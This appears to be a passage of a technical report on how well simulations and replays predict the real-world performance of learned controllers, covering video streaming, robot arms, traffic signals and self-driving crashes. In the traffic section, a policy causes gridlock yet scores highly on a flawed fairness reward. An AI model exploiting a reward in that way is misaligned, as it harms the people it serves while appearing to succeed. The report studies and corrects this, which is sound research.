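With these amounts of video, a trial will detect a true difference equal to the margin only about half the time, and raising that chance to 80% takes twice as much video. Yan and colleagues give a lower estimate, about two years of video to distinguish algorithms that differ by 15%, but this seems too low given the intervals from their own trial.

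A large enough service could run the 39-year trial quickly. YouTube reportedly serves more than 60 million streams at any moment, and at that rate the trial would take about 20 minutes. But a larger sample reduces only random error, so it would not correct the bias in a trial whose viewers were unrepresentative.

### Why replaying a recording misleads

Engineers can't run a trial of several months for every idea, so they test most ideas on recordings. They take the network speeds from a real session and use the buffer equation to calculate what would have happened if another algorithm had chosen the chunks. This method, called trace-driven simulation, assumes that the network would have run at the same speed whatever the algorithm chose.

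The measured download speed often depends on the size of the video chunk. A download starts slowly while the sender tests how much the connection can carry, and a small chunk may finish before the speed has built up. A cautious algorithm, which requests smaller chunks, therefore records lower speeds than an ambitious one on the same connection.

Suppose that a connection delivers small chunks at 4 megabits per second and large ones at 6. An engineer replays a recording made with small chunks to test an algorithm that chooses 11-megabit ones. Each chunk holds two seconds of video but takes 2.75 seconds to arrive in the replay, so the buffer shrinks by 0.75 seconds per chunk until it runs out and the video stalls. On the real connection, each chunk would take 1.83 seconds, so the buffer would grow and the video would not stall.

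Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, used Puffer's random assignment to correct this bias. A simplified version of their argument treats the recorded speed m as a product:

m = a × u

Here u is the hidden condition of the connection, and a depends on the chunk size the algorithm chose. For example, one algorithm might always pick small chunks and record an average of 4 megabits per second, while another always picks large ones and records 6. Because viewers were assigned at random, the average of u is the same in both groups, so the ratio of the two values of a must be 6/4, or 1.5. If a small chunk arrived at 2 megabits per second, a large one would have arrived at 3.

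The calculation requires randomisation because otherwise the viewers who received large chunks might have had better connections, and the ratio would mix the effect of those connections with the effect of chunk size.

Real algorithms vary their choices and real connections are more complicated, so CausalSim uses three neural networks. The first estimates the hidden condition from the choice and the recorded speed. The second is trained to identify which algorithm was running from that estimate alone, while the first is trained to make this impossible. If this succeeds, the estimate describes the connection and contains no information about the algorithm. The third network predicts what would have happened under a different choice.

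The team tested CausalSim on 230,000 Puffer sessions over slow connections, leaving out one algorithm at a time and predicting its results from data on the others. CausalSim's predictions of time stalled were wrong by 2 to 28%, compared with 49 to 68% for plain replay. An ordinary neural network trained on the same logs was wrong by 29 to 187%, so using a more flexible model did not remove the bias and sometimes made the errors worse. CausalSim also made mistakes, such as ranking two similar algorithms in the wrong order.

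A live test gave more convincing evidence for CausalSim. On Puffer, an existing algorithm called BOLA had stalled 82% more than buffer-based control, and the team suspected poor settings. They tried over 150 variants in simulation in two days and chose one. Plain replay predicted that this variant would stall 1.34 times as much as buffer-based control, while CausalSim predicted that it would stall less. With real viewers, its stall rate was about 0.7 times that of buffer-based control. The team could deploy only one variant, but the two simulators had predicted opposite effects, and the trial clearly favoured CausalSim.

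The correction needs data from a randomised trial of several sufficiently different algorithms, so it can make field tests more useful but cannot replace them. It also requires that the controller have no effect on the hidden conditions. One viewer's choice of chunk hardly changes the capacity of an internet link, but a cooling controller changes how much heat a building's walls have stored, and that heat affects every later reading.

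### Simulation recovers, then stumbles abroad

Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming* that reinforcement learning in simulation could work very well for video, despite what the 2020 trial might suggest. They suspected that training had suffered from too many easy examples, since fewer than 6.5% of Puffer's recorded connections had average speeds too low for the sharpest video. They grouped the recordings by characteristics and made the rare groups appear more often in training.

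Their controller then ran on Puffer for a year, in a trial that streamed 58.9 years of video. It cut stalled time by 78% compared with Fugu and by 81% compared with buffer-based control, and it also improved picture quality. These effects are far larger than the margins of error that were a problem in earlier studies. The controller had learned by replaying recorded speeds, so a biased simulator can evidently still be good enough for training. A version trained on randomly chosen recordings also did well, which suggests that the controller's design explains part of the improvement.

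Rare cases mattered for Fugu too. In *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning*, Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever (2024) examined almost 900 days of Puffer data and found that retraining Fugu every day improved picture quality by only 0.17% and reduced time stalled by about 4% on average, with large swings from month to month. Fresh data added little because most of it described connections that the model already handled well. When they selected training examples for their rarity, stalling fell by 14% with only seven retrainings in nine months.

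All these results came from a single server at Stanford and viewers in the United States. In *Into the Wild*, Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025) put servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai and paid 11,156 people in 93 countries to watch short videos. Video stalled nearly four times as much under Patel's two controllers, which had been so successful on Puffer, as under Fugu. Under buffer-based control, which by then ranked last on Puffer, it stalled about as little as under Fugu.

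This small trial covered 510 hours of video, only 20 of them from Mumbai, and the average session lasted under three minutes. Short sessions give extra weight to the first few seconds, when the buffer is nearly empty. Still, stalls were much more frequent than on Puffer and the differences between algorithms were large, so the main result is probably sound. Simulation on Puffer's recordings had prepared the controllers only for Puffer's viewers.

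Those viewers had also changed. Between February 2019 and February 2025, stalling time under one unchanged version of Fugu fell by about half. Hoffman and colleagues suspect survivorship bias: people with poor connections gave up on the site, while people with good ones came back. Faster home internet could also explain some of the fall. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair among the site's viewers, but those viewers may not resemble the people a controller will serve elsewhere.

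### Trials with 30 million viewers

Commercial services can measure much smaller effects. In *Towards User-level QoE*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a system that adjusts the bitrate algorithm to how well each viewer tolerates stalls. The test covered 30 million daily users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. For the first five days, the test and control groups had the same software, which showed how much they differed without the new system. The test group then had the new system for five days.

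Time stalled fell by 1.29%, with a standard error of 0.10 percentage points, or a margin of about ±0.2%. That margin is about 75 times narrower than Puffer's. Viewing time rose by 0.15%, a tiny but statistically clear increase. For people on slow connections, stalling fell by up to 15%.

The system had looked far more impressive in simulation, where it raised the share of videos that viewers finished by 41 to 43% under simple rules for when viewers stop watching. Finishing a video and total viewing time are different measures, so the gap between simulation and the field cannot be calculated exactly. The simulated viewers left only because of stalls, but more than 90% of Kuaishou's real users have no stalls on a typical day and leave for other reasons.

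The standard score for streaming algorithms combines video quality, changes in quality and stalls. In an earlier five-day test on the same platform, the algorithm with the best score produced no reliable increase in how long people watched. Even a simulator that predicted the score perfectly would not have revealed this.

The newest proposals still rely heavily on recordings. *ReForge* (2026) uses a language model to revise bitrate rules, along with a simulator that runs 8,192 sessions in about half a second. The revised rules still performed better when they controlled a real player in a browser. However, the connection speed still came from recordings, so the test checked the player software but not the replay assumption. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026) adds a checker that overrides risky choices by learned controllers on satellite connections, and uses replay to decide whether a new version of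 the checker is fit to deploy. Each override changes the size of a download, and possibly its speed, so replay could give a misleading estimate of how a new version would perform.

### What a plant cannot copy

Puffer's main comparison contained 637,189 streams, and each had almost no effect on the others. A distillation column, by contrast, is a single process, and its state in the afternoon depends on what the controller did that morning. Alternating controllers daily on a column gives at most a few dozen comparisons in a season, and neighbouring days are not fully independent.

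Outcomes also arrive quickly in video streaming. Fugu's predictions can be checked within seconds, and a whole session is often over in minutes, whereas wear on a compressor or dirt in a heat exchanger may take months to show. Rawat finds that companies deploy reinforcement learning more often where repeated decisions produce dense records and frequent feedback, conditions that fit streaming much better than heavy industry.

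Video streaming suits field trials mainly because failures do little harm. The version of Fugu trained in the emulator performed terribly for real viewers, but the researchers could leave it running long enough to measure how badly. A similar policy in a chemical plant might never be allowed to run, and would have to be stopped at once if it were. Researchers also have much less freedom to experiment on mobile phone networks, even though these have plenty of users and fast feedback. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), safety and service guarantees tightly restrict experiments on live networks, so engineers usually train controllers in simulators or digital twins.

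Viewers bore any risk from these tests. Puffer's viewers had signed up for a study, although they did not know which algorithm they had. Kuaishou tested its system on ordinary traffic, which raises a question of consent even when the worst outcome is a frozen picture.

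## Robots and traffic signals: how well simulated results predict real ones

The Puffer trial showed that a simulator can misjudge which of several controllers is best. Robotics researchers check for this fault by running the same policies in simulation and on a real robot arm, then comparing the results. Recent robot policies take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl", and can attempt many tasks. Real trials are slow because someone has to put the objects back and record what happened after every attempt, so researchers would like to rely more on simulation.

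### Right scores and right rankings

A simulator can rank policies correctly even when its estimates of how often each one succeeds are wrong. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) argue that the ranking matters more to researchers, who mainly want to know whether a change has improved a policy. But a plant owner who has to decide whether a policy stays within a fixed safety limit needs the success rate itself to be accurate.

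The simplest check on the scores is the mean bias error, the average of the simulated success rates minus the real ones. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses it for surgical robot policies. Most studies also report the Pearson correlation. If policy i succeeds at a rate Sᵢ in simulation and Rᵢ in reality, and S̄ and R̄ are the averages over all the policies, then

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²]

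The correlation is 1 if the real rates rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and near 0 if there is no linear relation between them.

Li and colleagues introduced a measure of ranking errors called mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each policy, they find all the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real success rate among those pairs. MMRV is the average of these maximums over all the policies. Swapping two almost equally good policies therefore raises MMRV much less than swapping a good one with a bad one.

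The table shows two invented simulators, X and Y, tested on three policies.

| | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A succeeds | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Policy B succeeds | 60% | 35% | 45% |
| Policy C succeeds | 40% | 20% | 55% |
| Mean bias error | | −25 points | 0 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.13 |

Simulator X's scores are all off by at least 20 points, but they rank the policies correctly. Simulator Y's errors average to zero, and it predicts policy A's score exactly, but a developer relying on it would choose policy C over policy B, even though B scores 20 points higher in reality.

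Correlations can mislead when researchers have only a few policies to compare. *H2RBench* (2026) had four methods per task, too few for a stable ranking measure, so it calculated its correlations over all 16 combinations of method and task. Pooling tasks this way can hide ranking errors within each task. Suppose two policies succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task and 20% and 10% on a hard one, and a simulator swaps the two policies' scores on each task. The simulator ranks the worse policy first on both tasks, but the pooled correlation is still 0.96 because both policies score much lower on the hard task, in simulation as in reality. *H2RBench* sensibly reports MMRV for each task as well.

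### SIMPLER and its successors

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for two widely used robot arms, without trying to copy a laboratory exactly. They replayed recorded movements in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed nearly the same path. They also pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. Over about 1,500 trials, they found that success in simulation correlated strongly with success on real robots for the policies of the time.

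*AutoEval* (2025) found that a later policy, Open-π0, did very poorly in SIMPLER at putting a toy aubergine in a sink but usually managed it on the real robot. The gap between simulated and real results depends on the policy, so SIMPLER may predict a new policy's results poorly even if it predicted older ones well. *AutoEval* automates the real tests instead of simulating them. It uses learned software to judge each attempt and reset the scene, which cuts the human time needed by more than 99%.

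*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER with two newer simulators. It tested five recent policies on nine tabletop tasks, in 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. The trials varied in lighting and image quality, layout, instruction wording and objects.

| Simulator | Average correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 |
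| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 |

The averages combine very different results. VLA-Arena's correlation was 0.99 when the wording changed but 0.24 when the lighting and image quality changed. SIMPLER did not test unfamiliar objects, which hurt the policies most in reality. REALM was the only one of the three to reproduce the real order of difficulty across all four kinds of change.

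In one REALM task, the researchers replaced a banana with a carrot, a cucumber and three other objects. This changed the policies' success rates but not their ranking. The stable ranking is encouraging for anyone choosing between policies, but a simulated success rate means little on its own if changing the object can change it.

The real rankings are uncertain too. Each real success rate is based on about 45 attempts, five per task, so its margin of error can be as large as 15 percentage points. Some of the simulators' apparent ranking errors may come from errors in the real results.

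### Video models as simulators

Building a physics simulator means modelling every object, and soft materials and liquids are especially difficult. A video model instead learns from recordings how scenes change and generates the next frames directly. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) trained Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 further on recordings of robots. The model receives the opening images from the robot's four cameras and the movements that the policy chooses. It generates the images the cameras would show next, the policy responds to them, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

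The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot and checked the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones, but the predictions were too low. Like X in the invented example, the simulator is useful for choosing a policy but unreliable for predicting how well it will work.

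The team then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to the opening image, and recreated each scene on a real table. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would do the least harm and unfamiliar objects the most. Across these changes the correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06. The order of difficulty is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence because there were only four conditions, and four pairs of random numbers will have a correlation of at least 0.86 about one time in fourteen.

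Predictions were worst in the situations where robots most need testing. The model simulated contact poorly, particularly with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. With unfamiliar objects, every policy did so badly that the simulator barely distinguished between them. Eight-second videos are also too short for many useful jobs, and the team had not yet managed to generate consistent video for a minute or more.

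Choromanski and colleagues also searched for dangerous behaviour by adding hazards to the opening images. When they told the simulated robot "Quick, grab the red block!" with a person's hand nearby, its gripper touched the hand. In another scene, it closed a laptop without removing a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same things when the team repeated the scenes with props. An imperfect simulator is useful for this because engineers can check each suspected danger on hardware without putting anyone at risk. A simulated video in which nothing goes wrong is much less informative, especially if the danger involves the kind of contact that the simulator predicts badly.

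### Traffic signals with one mismatch at a time

Comparing a controller's results in simulation with its results on a real robot shows how large the gap is but seldom what caused it, because many things differ at once. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) separated the causes for learned traffic-signal controllers. They trained policies in one traffic simulator, CityFlow, and tested them in another, SUMO, which stood in for the real world. Both sides of the comparison were therefore simulated, although the team based its ten road networks on five real places in the United States, Germany and China.

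They first adjusted the simulators until a policy produced nearly the same average journey time in both, with differences of 0.3 to 19 seconds. Then they introduced one kind of mismatch at a time, covering the same four sources that Da and colleagues identify: observations, actions, the traffic's response, and the reward. They used 33 settings in all and tried 18 remedies, each against the kinds of mismatch it was meant for.

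At a junction in Bullhead City, Arizona, journeys under a learned signal controller averaged 118 seconds in the training simulator. In SUMO, with sensors that could detect vehicles only within 100 metres of the stop line, the average rose to 2,333 seconds, or 39 minutes. With a conventional signal that changes every 30 seconds, journeys averaged 183 seconds. This signal uses no sensors, so sensor faults cannot affect it, which would make it a useful backup for a learned controller.

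Delayed actions hurt performance the most overall. The learned controller chose an action every 10 seconds, which took effect immediately in training but 20 to 60 seconds later in SUMO. This was also one of the easiest problems to fix. Two remedies removed most of the performance gap by predicting what the traffic would look like when the action took effect. Training a policy with the same delay but without this prediction closed far less of the gap.

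No remedy was reliable for sensor errors, altered traffic or a different reward, and a remedy that helped at one junction could do harm at another. When vehicle counts were noisy at the Bullhead City junction, domain randomisation reduced the increase in journey time from 1,331 seconds to 17. At a quiet junction in Ingolstadt with milder noise, it raised the increase from 9 seconds to 78. Methods that estimated what had changed, such as the true number of vehicles behind a noisy reading, tended to do better than methods that tried to make the policy insensitive to the change.

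Al Rafi and colleagues also found a flaw in one of their rewards, which measured fairness by comparing the number of vehicles served on each approach to a junction. A policy that caused gridlock scored very well because it served every approach equally badly. They added a penalty for waiting time, after which gridlock no longer earned a high score.

Testing in a second simulator let the team try thousands of combinations without making real drivers wait. But the size of each gap depends on settings the researchers chose. They based some on field evidence, including a study in which a quarter of 2,263 motorway sensors reported no data, and deliberately made others extreme. The finding that delays are the worst problem may not hold on streets where delays are short. Every result comes from a single training run, and real mismatches occur together.

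### Near-total failure on cheap hardware

*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap on real equipment that costs less than $400, not counting the two computers. One computer runs the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The other receives images of the screen from a camera and sends keystrokes through a device that imitates a keyboard. A failing policy can't hurt anyone or break anything, so the researchers could let it fail completely.

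They measured performance with the human-normalised score:

score = (agent − random play) / (average human − random play)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. One policy was trained in simulation, one with a camera while the game still paused for each decision, and one on the full hardware, where the game kept running.

| Test | Policy trained in simulation | Policy trained on the equipment being tested |
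|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Camera added, game waits | 0.006 | 0.65 |
| Full hardware, game keeps running | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The policy trained in simulation performed more than eleven times as well as a human in simulation, but barely better than random play on the hardware. The camera alone was enough to ruin its performance, although the image was only slightly blurred, distorted and darker, and a person could easily have played from it.

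Training on the hardware helped a great deal but took 19 days, compared with about seven hours in simulation. The resulting policies were also fragile. Moving the cropped camera image up by five pixels cut the score on the full hardware from 0.49 to 0.02. A policy can evidently pass a field test on one installation and then fail there if the camera moves slightly. Zhou and colleagues expect policies to transfer poorly even between two copies of their platform, and advise other groups to train on their own copy.

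The experiment used one game, one standard learning algorithm and one training run for each system. The researchers did not try to prepare the simulated policy for a camera, for instance by varying the images during training. The result shows how badly an unprepared policy can fail, and the simulated score of 11.6 did not predict that failure. Better-prepared policies, such as the controllers for TCV, have done far better.

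### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

Robotics researchers often test a policy in only 20 to 40 real trials. If it succeeds in half of 30 trials, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Simulated trials can reduce that margin, even when the simulator's scores are biased, if engineers run some of the same scenarios in the simulator and on the real robot.

The method uses what statisticians call a control variate, a second quantity that varies with the one of interest and whose average they know. Suppose that engineers choose n scenarios at random from those the robot will meet. In each scenario they record the real outcome F, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the simulated outcome G. They also run so many other scenarios in the simulator that they know its overall average, θ, almost exactly. Their estimate of the real success rate is

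estimate = F̄ − β(Ḡ − θ)

where F̄ and Ḡ are the averages over the n paired trials, and β sets the size of the correction. If the simulated robot did better in these n scenarios than it does in general, they were probably easy ones, and the formula lowers the real result to allow for that. For example, a robot succeeds in 70% of its real trials. The simulator gives 55% for the same scenarios and 50% for scenarios in general. With β = 0.8, the estimate is 70 − 0.8 × 5 = 66%.

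A constant bias in the simulator has no effect on the estimate. Adding 20 points to every simulated score raises Ḡ and θ equally, so the correction stays the same. What matters is how closely F and G vary together. The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)]

This is smallest when β = Cov(F, G)/Var(G). Substituting that value gives

(1/n) × Var(F) × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the paired outcomes. Real trials alone would have a variance of Var(F)/n, so n paired trials are worth n/(1 − ρ²) ordinary ones. At ρ = 0.8, 100 real trials count for 100/0.36, or about 278. At ρ = 0.3 they count for only 100/0.91, or about 110.

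The benefit is smaller when simulated trials are limited. In *Sim2Val*, Rachel Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that with n real trials and k extra simulated trials, the factor becomes 1 − ρ² × k/(k + n). The table applies their formula to 100 real trials.

| Correlation ρ | Worth with 100 extra simulated trials | With 900 | With unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 105 | 109 | 110 |
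| 0.5 | 114 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 147 | 236 | 278 |
| 0.95 | 182 | 533 | 1,026 |

A simulator with a correlation ρ below about 0.5 is hardly worth building for this purpose. ρ measures how well the simulator predicts which scenarios one particular policy will do well in. The correlations reported for SIMPLER and Veo compare several policies or conditions instead, so a simulator might rank policies perfectly and still have a low ρ.

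Luo and colleagues report results at both extremes of how well simulation predicts reality. For a self-driving car at junctions, they paired 138 real scenes with simulated versions and added 781 more simulated scenes. The simulated and real distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. Using the simulated scenes cut the variance of the estimate by 83%, making it about as precise as an estimate from 807 real scenes. Such close agreement is not surprising, because the simulator had reconstructed recorded drives and the same policy drove in both. A new policy that drives differently would need new pairs of real and simulated scenes.

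For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance hardly changed. The team then used 50 of its 200 paired trials to train a model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. The correlation rose to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6%, because those 50 trials could no longer contribute to the estimate.

### A guaranteed margin costs more trials

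The formula treats ρ and the variances as known, but engineers have to estimate them from the same few trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, warn that the resulting confidence interval may be too narrow. Their method, SureSim, gives intervals that hold at the stated confidence level for any number of trials, as long as the scenarios are a random sample. It adds the average difference between real and simulated outcomes in the paired trials to the average simulated result, which is equivalent to fixing β at 1.

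The tests used a robot arm that picked up about 120 different objects, mostly toy food, with 60 paired trials at a time. For a policy that had learned only to pick up a tomato, the correlation was 0.72 and the method saved about a quarter of the real trials. The saving would be nearly half under the control-variate formula, so the guarantee reduces it considerably. Because β is fixed, a poor simulator can also make the estimate worse. If F and G have equal variance, the variance of the estimate changes by a factor of 2(1 − ρ), an increase of 40% at ρ = 0.3.

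For a second policy, the correlation depended on a single starting position. When the team placed objects in four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved about a fifth of the trials. When they left out the fourth position, which was harder for the robot, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved no trials. The simulator correctly predicted that the fourth position would be difficult but could not predict the smaller differences among the other three.

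A simulator's accuracy can also differ between ordinary and rare conditions, which is more dangerous. Suppose that a robot fails whenever its camera faces low sun, which happens in 1% of scenarios, and that the simulator always predicts success in those scenarios. There is a 37% chance that 100 randomly chosen real trials will include none of them. The engineers would then measure a correlation that reflects only ordinary conditions, and a million more simulated trials would make them more confident in an estimate that ignores the fault. Even if they estimated the average success rate correctly, the fault would lower it by only one percentage point. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes representative scenarios and estimates only averages.

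The method may be unusable for dangerous failures. If all 100 real trials end safely, F is the same every time, so the engineers can't calculate a correlation. They are left with the 3/n rule, which excludes only failure rates above about 3%. To learn more about low sun, they would have to deliberately test the robot in it and separately estimate how often it occurs.

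## Self-driving cars: testing among people who did not volunteer

Robot arms mostly fail in laboratories, around people who have agreed to be there. A self-driving car shares the road with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. Developers have to test on public roads because no simulator or test track reproduces everything that people do in a street. They also need a great deal of this testing, because fatal crashes are very rare per mile.

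### How many miles would be enough?

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. By the 3/n rule explained earlier, the answer is 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

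| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

In 2016, even the smallest mileage figure for deaths seemed out of reach, because Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in seven years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has now almost reached that figure. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026.

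But the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In one crash, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. At the 2013 rate for human drivers, there would be about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, and by chance there would be one or none about a fifth of the time. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

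The answer may come sooner than the table suggests, because a large improvement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than a 20% one. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, 600 million miles would be enough to show it about 85% of the time. The fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it could reach that distance within a few years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the miles already driven can support strong claims about them.

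A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only the miles a car has driven. The contributor argues that developers always take many other precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. This criticism is fair, but the same contributor adds that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on how confident the engineers were at the start.

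### Tempe, March 2018: a pedestrian the software kept forgetting

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 45 mph under the control of Uber's own driving software. One employee sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to be ready to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings.

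| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Detected an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
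| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected her in time, but the software could not predict where she was going. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking steadily across the road. It also predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lanes, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

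More miles alone would not have solved this problem. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it with motorised dummies on a closed course. The company therefore knew about the hazard but had prepared only the operators for it, not the software.

Uber suppressed emergency braking because it worried that false alarms could make a car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It gave the operator no warning during that second. Afterwards it braked hard only if this would prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

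A rough calculation shows how much difference that second made. When the software detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the woman. Police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so its stopping distance was 19.3²/(2 × 9), or about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at much less than the actual 39 mph.

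The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The factory brake avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours the brake. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

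Uber had thus switched off a ready-made backup controller without fully replacing it. When the company resumed road tests nine months later, it had removed the technical obstacles to leaving the factory brake on by changing its own radar frequency and deciding which system had priority.

### The human supervisor as an untested safeguard

These decisions left the operator as the main protection. The NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

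The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had looked towards the bottom of the centre console, where she kept her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB also blamed Uber's risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

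Uber could have discovered this, since every car had a camera facing the operator. But it seldom checked the video unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that it had ever reviewed hers. She had even received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. In the few checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, and it should have seen from this that the safeguard was unreliable.

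In autumn 2017 Uber had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. A new tablet made it easier to record unusual events, and single crews allowed the company to run more cars. The change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a colleague who would probably have noticed the television show.

If hazards arise at random, an operator who looks down for 34% of the drive will be looking away when about one in three hazards begins. Engineers would not accept an interlock that unreliable. The interlock in the earlier plant example could fail on at most one in a thousand occasions.

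An operator's reliability also depends on the software being supervised. An operator who has to take over every few minutes will probably stay alert, but one who has to do so once a month may not. Human supervision can therefore become less reliable as the software improves, and an operator failure rate measured with early software may not hold for later versions. Companies could test for this by tracking where operators look during road tests and by timing their responses to deliberate faults on a closed course.

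When Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited speed to 25 mph and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB considered these changes a start. It also criticised Arizona, which had let Uber test without applying for approval, and recommended that the state require developers to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators.

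### San Francisco, October 2023: a safe stop that caused harm

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running cars in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, which hit her too. According to Cruise, its software then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. The car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging the woman underneath it. InsideEVs reported that it reached 7.7 mph.

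Pulling over, usually a sensible response to a minor collision, caused further harm here because the car's software had assessed the crash incorrectly. A chemical plant's interlock can often shut off the feed and leave the process in a known safe state, but a car has no action that is safe in every situation. Stopping in traffic can cause another crash, and moving can injure someone who is trapped.

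Cruise then handled the disclosure badly. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated it, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities regulator. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. The company planned to show a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging. They were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. Journalists saw a version that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

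NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, did receive the full video within hours, and San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies saw it without interruption and discussed the dragging with Cruise. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Cruise paused its driverless service in every city and that its chief executive resigned.

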